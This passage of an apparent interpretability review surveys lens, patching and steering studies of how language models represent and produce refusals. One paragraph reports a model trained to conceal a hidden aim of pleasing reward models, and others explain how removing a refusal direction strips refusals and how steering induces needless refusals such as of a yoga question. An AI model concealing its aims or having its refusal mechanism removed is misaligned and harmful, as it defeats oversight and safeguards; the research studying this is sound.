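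Tuning did not make the models better at suppressing a forbidden concept. The base and tuned versions each copied out a sentence under an instruction not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and in both the forbidden concept reached the top five in nearly every trial. In the tuned model, "damn" also reached the top five in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%, compared with 30% and 17% in the base model. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as a sign that the tuned model monitors its own processing. They haven't shown that failing to suppress the concept causes these words to appear, and the wording of the instruction might be enough to produce them.

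Whether a concealed concept is visible can depend on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues examined another model, which had false beliefs about reward models and had learned to conceal its aim of pleasing them. At the start of its replies, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", the Jacobian lens listed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 tokens. Neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word, whether the questions were neutral or touched on the hidden beliefs. Finding nothing with the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that a model is concealing nothing. However, the researchers knew which two words to look for, and an auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice them among many ordinary ones.

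Holding a word internally can even help a model avoid saying it. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Claude either to name the country or to name a different one. Then they removed the component for "France" at one of two depths and measured how likely the model was to say it, over 63 such items:

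| Where they removed the concept | Asked to name it | Asked to name something else |
|---|---|---|
| 38% to 54% of the way through the layers | Almost no change | About five times as likely to say it by mistake |
| 75% to 92% of the way through | Less likely to say it | Even less likely to say it |

Removing a different concept of the same kind at the earlier depth caused a much smaller rise in mistakes, so general disruption doesn't explain the result. The model apparently uses the concept "France" at the earlier depth to identify the word to avoid, but the same concept promotes that word at the later depth. Removing the concept of a forbidden word from the middle of the network could therefore make a model more likely to say the word.

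Layer 32 of Gemma's 42 is about three-quarters of the way through the model, near the start of the later range. If the depths correspond, the "smile" that the logit lens shows there is more likely a candidate for output than a representation of what to avoid. But Gemma is a different model, and it learned its secret word from training rather than from a question in the prompt, so the comparison is only suggestive.

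## Testing which layers cause the change: studies from 2024 to 2026

A lens can show "smile" at layer 32 of a Taboo model without revealing whether the model uses the word to write its hints. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that a model can also rely on information that never appears among the lens's top tokens.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found two mismatches between what a probe can read and what affects the answer in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors at the objects' positions affected the answer, though a probe could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from the vectors at those positions, but replacing them had little effect, apparently because attention had stopped carrying information from there to the position that produces the answer.

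To find causes, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes. They can use activation patching, as Rana did with word bans, or steering, which strengthens or weakens a chosen direction in the residual stream.

### What patching can test

Patching needs two prompts that lead to different outputs, such as a harmful request that the model refuses and a similar harmless one that it answers. The researcher runs both and saves the internal values from one, the donor. The other prompt, the recipient, then runs again with one saved value in place of its own, and all later layers compute as usual. If *m* is some measure of the output, such as the difference between two words' logits, the effect of patching at layer ℓ is

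$$E_\ell = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}$$

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it moved the output all the way to the donor's.

According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying activations from a run with the behavior into one without it tests whether those activations are sufficient to produce the behavior, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether the replaced activations were necessary for it.

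The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose either of two attention heads can make "Sorry" the top word by itself. Copying one head's output into the harmless run produces "Sorry", so each head is sufficient. Replacing one head's output in the harmful run changes nothing, because the other head still makes "Sorry" the top word, so neither looks necessary. If "Sorry" became the top word only when both heads promoted it, each head would be necessary but not sufficient.

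Real models have backups of this kind. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* that removing some of the features behind a refusal can activate others that had been inactive, so removing one part at a time may understate how much each contributes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of output measure and the way the second prompt is constructed can also change the conclusions drawn about the same model.

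### A word that appears four layers after the choice

An invented ten-layer model shows how a lens and a patch can point to different layers. The model begins every reply with "Sorry" or "Sure". At the last position of the prompt, attention in layer 5 reads from the request and, if the request is harmful, adds a flag to the residual stream. The flag is a direction that doesn't match either word's row in the unembedding matrix. Layers 6 to 8 don't use it. The MLP in layer 9 then raises the logit of "Sorry" by 4 if the flag is present and the logit of "Sure" by 4 if it isn't.

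These are the results for a harmful request, where each number is the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure":

| Layer | Lens reading after this layer | What this layer adds directly | Final value after patching in the harmless run's vector here | Final value if this layer adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| 9 | +4 | +4 | −4 | 0 |

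The lens shows nothing until layer 9. The third column, an example of direct logit attribution, also points to that layer. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this method identifies the components that write an answer, not just the layer where it becomes visible. But patching changes the outcome from layer 5 onwards, because by then the vector at the last position already determines which word the model will output. The last column shows that the model needs both layers, since it chooses the wrong word without layer 5 and favors neither word without layer 9.

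A tuned lens, which can skip ahead to the final output, might give a different answer and show "Sorry" at layer 5. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a shift of this kind in how a model gets from "best" to "worst". The logit lens showed the relevant computation only in layers 9 to 11, while a tuned lens showed it starting six layers earlier.

The text position matters as much as the layer. If the researcher instead patched the positions of the request, replacing their vectors after layer 4 would change the reply, but replacing them after layer 5 would not, because layer 5 would already have used the original vectors. The model's choice would therefore seem to occur before or after layer 5, depending on which positions the researcher patched.

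### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues used steering to study refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the residual stream over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted:

$$r_\ell = \operatorname{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{harmful}) - \operatorname{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{harmless})$$

They did this for every layer and each template position after the request, then kept the direction that worked best in tests for each model. Removing this refusal direction from the residual stream greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

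This is strong evidence that the direction affects refusal, but much weaker evidence about which layers matter. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and every position, so that result can't show at which layer it was needed. They also added it at a single layer, but they had chosen that layer partly because adding the direction there worked. Other layers might normally determine whether the model refuses.

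Later studies have also cast doubt on whether the direction is unique. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each category of request and presents its steering results as evidence that the directions are relevant, without claiming that they mediate refusal. How well one direction works also depends on the model. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) tested a direction meant to capture the act of refusing. With that direction added, Llama-3.1 refused 96% of a set of ordinary requests and Qwen-2.5 refused 18%.

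Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used three methods to find three refusal directions in Qwen3-1.7B, for questions the model can't answer rather than dangerous ones. The directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet pushing the residual stream along any of them turned most confident wrong answers into the opening of a refusal, usually beginning with "As". Directions this far apart can have the same effect if each has some component along whatever the remaining computation responds to.

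Only about a third of those openings led to real refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same opening, without changing its activations, led to real refusals at the same rate. In that model, steering apparently did little more than determine the first words, which is a reason to judge steering experiments by the whole reply.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

The models refused the harmful requests that Arditi and colleagues used and accepted the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could represent either harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying cases where models wrongly accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. They used Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

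Zhao and colleagues read the residual stream at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the template, just before the reply. At each layer and position they calculated whether a vector *h* was closer to the average for refused harmful requests or to the average for accepted harmless ones:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

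At the end of the request, the score mostly followed harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model accepted still resembled other harmful requests. At the end of the template, the score mostly followed refusal, so a harmless request that the model was about to refuse resembled the refused harmful ones. This second pattern appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama-2.

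The difference between averages at the end of the request gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the end of the template gives a refusal direction. Adding either to harmless requests made Llama-3 refuse them. The harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where it caused refusals in 94% of cases, and the refusal direction at layer 11, where it caused them in 100%. Because both directions cause refusals, this test doesn't distinguish between them.

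Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Greater apparent harm should therefore produce a more affirmative answer. With harmless requests such as "how to kill the lights in my room", adding the harmfulness direction pushed Qwen2 towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

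The result for harmfulness is convincing, because a direction that only promoted refusal words could hardly have produced "Certainly". For the refusal direction, an unchanged "No" is weak evidence, since a direction with no effect would give the same result. But subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", which is easier to explain if the direction mainly affects whether the model sounds negative or affirmative than if it represents harm.

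#### How the two directions change with depth

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) compared the two directions at every layer of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The cosine similarity between the directions was highest around layer 12 and fell through layers 20 to 28. At layer 27 the directions were nearly perpendicular.

They also calculated harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of the replies. Around layer 12, all four directions lay close to a single axis. At layer 27, the two harmfulness directions still matched, as did the two refusal directions, but the two pairs had separated.

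This affects how to interpret steering. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, moving one unit along the first also moves 0.8 units along the second, compared with 0.1 units at a similarity of 0.1. In Llama-3, steering worked best at layers 9 and 11, close to the layer where the two directions are most alike in Llama-3.1. If the two versions of Llama are similar in this respect, part of the harmfulness direction's success at causing refusals may have come from its overlap with the refusal direction.

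Cosine similarity only measures how closely two directions align, so it doesn't show that Llama stops linking harm to refusal at layer 20. Chua and colleagues also computed both prompt directions from the same two sets of requests, so the directions differ only in the text position they came from. Some of the separation in the late layers may reflect a general difference between what the model stores at a template marker and at the end of a user's sentence, and have little to do with refusal.

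In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) fitted a separate harm direction at each layer of the same model. Harmful prompts had almost no component along it before about layer 8, and the component then rose steadily with depth. This can be compatible with the finding of Zhou, Yu and colleagues that simple classifiers could separate harmful requests from ordinary ones within the first few layers, because a classifier can use a small difference if it is consistent. For example, if harmful prompts averaged 0.02 and ordinary ones 0, with a spread of 0.005 within each group, a classifier would be almost perfect, but both curves would look flat on a plot that runs up to 0.4.

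The component also became noticeable at different layers depending on the content, at about layer 7 for jailbreaks and about layer 19 for social stereotypes. An average over all harmful prompts would hide this difference.

### Which Words a Model Fears

A single word can change whether a model refuses a request, even if the word is unrelated to the request. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (November 2026), Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita measured how such a word changes the residual stream. They use "fear" to mean the change in refusal that a word causes.

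#### The crossed design

The researchers combined 96 prompts with 24 word pairs, each containing a harm-related word and a neutral word of matched length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They added each word to the end of each prompt, which gave 2,304 combinations of a prompt and a pair. For each combination, they saved the residual stream at the last two positions before the reply, then subtracted the values for the neutral version from those for the harmful one. This subtraction removes everything the two versions share, including the effect of having a stray word at the end.

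They then split the difference *D* for prompt *p* and word pair *w* into four parts:

$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

Here μ is the average shift over all the combinations, *A* is the part that depends on the prompt, *B* is the part that depends on the word, and *I* is what remains. For example, suppose each shift is a single number, and two harmful words cause shifts of 5 and 3 in one prompt and 3 and 1 in another. Then μ is 3, *A* and *B* are each either 1 or −1, and *I* is 0. The squared shifts average 11, of which μ contributes 9, or 82%, and *A* and *B* contribute 1 each.

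In a late layer of Qwen3.5-4B, a 32-layer model, the shared part made up 30% of the squared shift at the first of the two positions, the prompt part 32%, the word part 15% and the remainder 23%. The shifts for different harmful words therefore had a good deal in common. For 21 of the 24 words, the average shift had a cosine similarity of at least 0.82 with the shared direction.

In the early layers, the shift just before the reply depended more on which word the researchers had added. From layer 12, the part shared across words was larger than the word-specific part. At the position of the added word, however, 70% to 88% of the difference remained specific to the word, and this portion barely predicted whether refusals would increase.

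Just before the reply, the shared direction predicted changes in refusal much better. Zhang and colleagues calculated the direction without the prompt or the word they were testing. After they removed the average effects of each prompt and each word, the rank correlation between the shift along this direction and the change in refusal was 0.65.

#### Changing the shared part

The researchers next changed the shared part directly. They subtracted a multiple *a* of the shared shift from the harmful version and added the same amount to the neutral version, so the difference between the two became

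$$D_{pw}(a) = (1 - 2a)\,\mu + R_{pw}$$

where *R* is everything in the difference except the shared part. At *a* = 0.5, the first term disappears and the rest stays the same. In Qwen3.5-4B, the subtraction lowered refusals by 8.0 percentage points and the addition raised them by 8.6. Nearly all of the effect came from the last position before the reply.

Each of the eight models tested, which came from four families and had up to 27 billion parameters, responded to its own shared direction. Adding 1.5 times the average shift to prompts without an inserted word raised refusals by 4 to 39 points. In prompts with an inserted word, subtracting the same amount reversed 41% to 92% of the increase that the word had caused. Random directions of equal length changed refusals by at most 2 points.

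These results show that the direction affects refusal at one late layer, which the researchers set at the same relative depth in every model. They did not repeat the intervention layer by layer. The crossover at layer 12 is therefore a measurement of what the residual stream contains, and it comes from one model.

#### What writes the shift

Zhang and colleagues also traced which components of Qwen3.5-4B produce the shift along the shared direction. MLPs contribute 73%, and almost all of the shift is added from layer 18 on. Gated DeltaNet, which replaces ordinary attention in 24 of the model's 32 layers and carries information forward in a running summary of the text, contributes 24%. Ordinary attention, used in the other eight layers, contributes 3%, including only 1% from directly reading the added word.

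The harmful words didn't attract extra attention either. Summed over 128 heads, attention to them was 7.17, compared with 7.36 for the neutral words, a difference well within the margin of error. In contrast, the suppressor heads that enforce word bans in Llama-2 attend strongly to the forbidden word.

Attention or DeltaNet could be essential to the shift even while writing little of it directly. The MLPs at the end of the prompt can respond to the added word only after another component has carried information there. The vectors that heads would copy from the word's position distinguished unseen harmful words from neutral ones with 92% to 98% accuracy, so a small transfer could trigger a large response from the MLPs. Some earlier layers are essential to Llama-2's suppressor heads in a similarly indirect way.

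The results for layers 12 and 18 don't conflict, because they measure different things. The share at layer 12 describes what makes up the difference at that layer, however small that difference is. The figure for layer 18 describes where the model adds most of the shift along a direction that the researchers measured near the end of the network.

The study has no base models or training checkpoints. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that safety tuning created the shared direction.

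### What a vocabulary lens leaves out

The shared shift is an average over harm-related words with different meanings, so it may not correspond to any single word. A lens describes every vector using tokens from its vocabulary, and for this one it might return several harmful words, an apology or nothing recognizable. In Kazei's experiment, the refusal direction corresponded to the opening words of refusals, but confident wrong answers had no recognizable set of tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* similarly reports that most of a model's features lie outside the space the Jacobian lens describes.

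Even a clear reading may not show which meaning of a word produced its score. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives the example of "bug", which ranks above "insect" after a sentence about a programmer reporting a crash. The unembedding matrix has one row for "bug", so its score combines the software and insect meanings. Similarly, a high score for "kill" could come from text about violence or from a request about ending a computer process.

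Some relevant concepts are too broad for a single token to express. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) examined the features that make up one component of the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 42-layer chat model. At layer 9, the features concerned the content of requests, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions. At layer 31, they concerned apologies and safety warnings. A vocabulary lens is better suited to the layer 31 features, because refusals contain words such as "sorry". It could therefore make refusal seem to begin in late layers when earlier layers had already identified the kind of request.

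Removing the component at layer 31 changed how the model refused as well as how often. Formal refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 75%. Another 15% of replies deflected, changing the subject or reframing the request without openly refusing, and the remaining 10% neither refused nor deflected. An experimenter who tracked only the words "I" and "cannot" would count the deflections and the answers together.

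Meanings spread over several tokens cause a different problem. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tracks each name by the first token of every important word in it and uses the highest-ranked token. This is practical, but a name with three important words has more chances of a high rank than a name with one. The method also loses the words' combined meaning. Tracking "hate speech" through "hate" and "speech", for example, could give an equally high score to a passage about a person who hated public speaking.

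What a lens shows also depends on which position in the text it is applied to. Plots of refusal usually start at the last position of the prompt, but *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) reports that the model builds a refusal most actively just after the words that carry the request's key meaning. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) found that other positions still mattered late in the network, after patching seven cases in layers 51 to 55 of a 64-layer model. Replacing the vector at only the last position changed the refusal in four or five cases, depending on the layer, while replacing the vectors at 22 positions changed it in all seven.

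### Which layer shows it, writes it or is needed

Studies that seem to disagree about where a refusal happens have often measured different things. A lens or a classifier finds the layers where a change is visible, such as the middle layers where emotional words appear in lens readings of Llama-2. Direct logit attribution finds the layers that write the change into the output. Patching or removing a component tests whether the model needs that component to produce the change, or whether the component is enough by itself. In the invented ten-layer model, layer 5 determines that the word will be "Sorry", although the word becomes visible at layer 9, which writes it into the output.

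Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared several such measures in the same models. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with written reasoning before each decision, and a preference method called ORPO. In each resulting model, they measured the length of the refusal direction at each layer relative to the typical length of the activations, then patched each layer to find its effect on refusal.

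For Gemma, they also steered towards refusal at the five layers where the direction was longest and at the five where patching had the largest effect. The last two columns show how far each kind of steering lowered the rate of harmful answers, in percentage points:

| Training | Direction longest | Patching effect largest | Steering at the first set | Steering at the second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
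| Ordinary fine-tuning | Layers 27–31 | Layers 37–41 | 8 | 4.6 |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | Layers 22–26 | Layers 27, 28, 37, 39 and 40 | 18.8 | 5.8 |

The layers where patching had the largest effect were therefore not the best ones to steer. Qwen3 showed the same pattern after ordinary fine-tuning, with reductions of 28.2 and 10.8 points.

Nguyen and colleagues interpret the first set as layers that recognize harm and the second as layers that carry out the refusal. That may be right, but the two methods would tend to favor different depths even if it weren't. A patch near the end of the network has few layers after it that could undo its effect. In any model, replacing the last layer's output at the position that predicts the next word transfers the donor's prediction completely. Steering adds a vector to the activations, and more layers can amplify that vector when it is added earlier.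 A late peak in a patching curve is therefore weak evidence that the model's response is determined late. The layer where the curve first rises is more informative.

The training method also affected which components had the largest effect on refusal. In Llama, after ordinary fine-tuning, it was an attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal. After fine-tuning with reasoning, it was the MLP in layer 31, which promoted refusal. With ORPO, the effect was spread over many MLPs. These results give some support to the conjecture by Lee, Bai and colleagues that the training method helps determine where a model's behavior changes. But the measurements are somewhat noisy, since 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance across two runs of the same Gemma model.

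Tests of single components tend to find small effects. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) replaced the output of one attention head at a time in a Llama model that was refusing harmless requests. No head changed more than 3 of the 49 refusals, and the five most effective were all in layers 25 to 30. This could mean that late heads matter most, or that components in many layers contribute but later ones can compensate when an early one is changed. Reproducing a word ban in Llama-2 took 35 components, and patching toxic neurons reproduced only a small share of DPO's effect, which also suggests that these changes are widely distributed.

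Patching between two models could directly distinguish late suppression from early diversion for a single swear word. A researcher would run the tuned and untuned versions of GPT-2 medium on "Holy", copy the tuned model's residual stream into the untuned one after a chosen layer, and run the untuned model's remaining layers. If suppression is late, the swear word should return unless the copy comes from the last few layers, because the tuned model's middle layers still promote it. If diversion is early, "cow" should already outrank the swear word when the copy comes from the middle of the network. Training barely changed GPT-2's weights, so the untuned layers should process the copied vectors normally. The neuron patching by Yang, Sondej and colleagues doesn't test how early the swear word falls behind.
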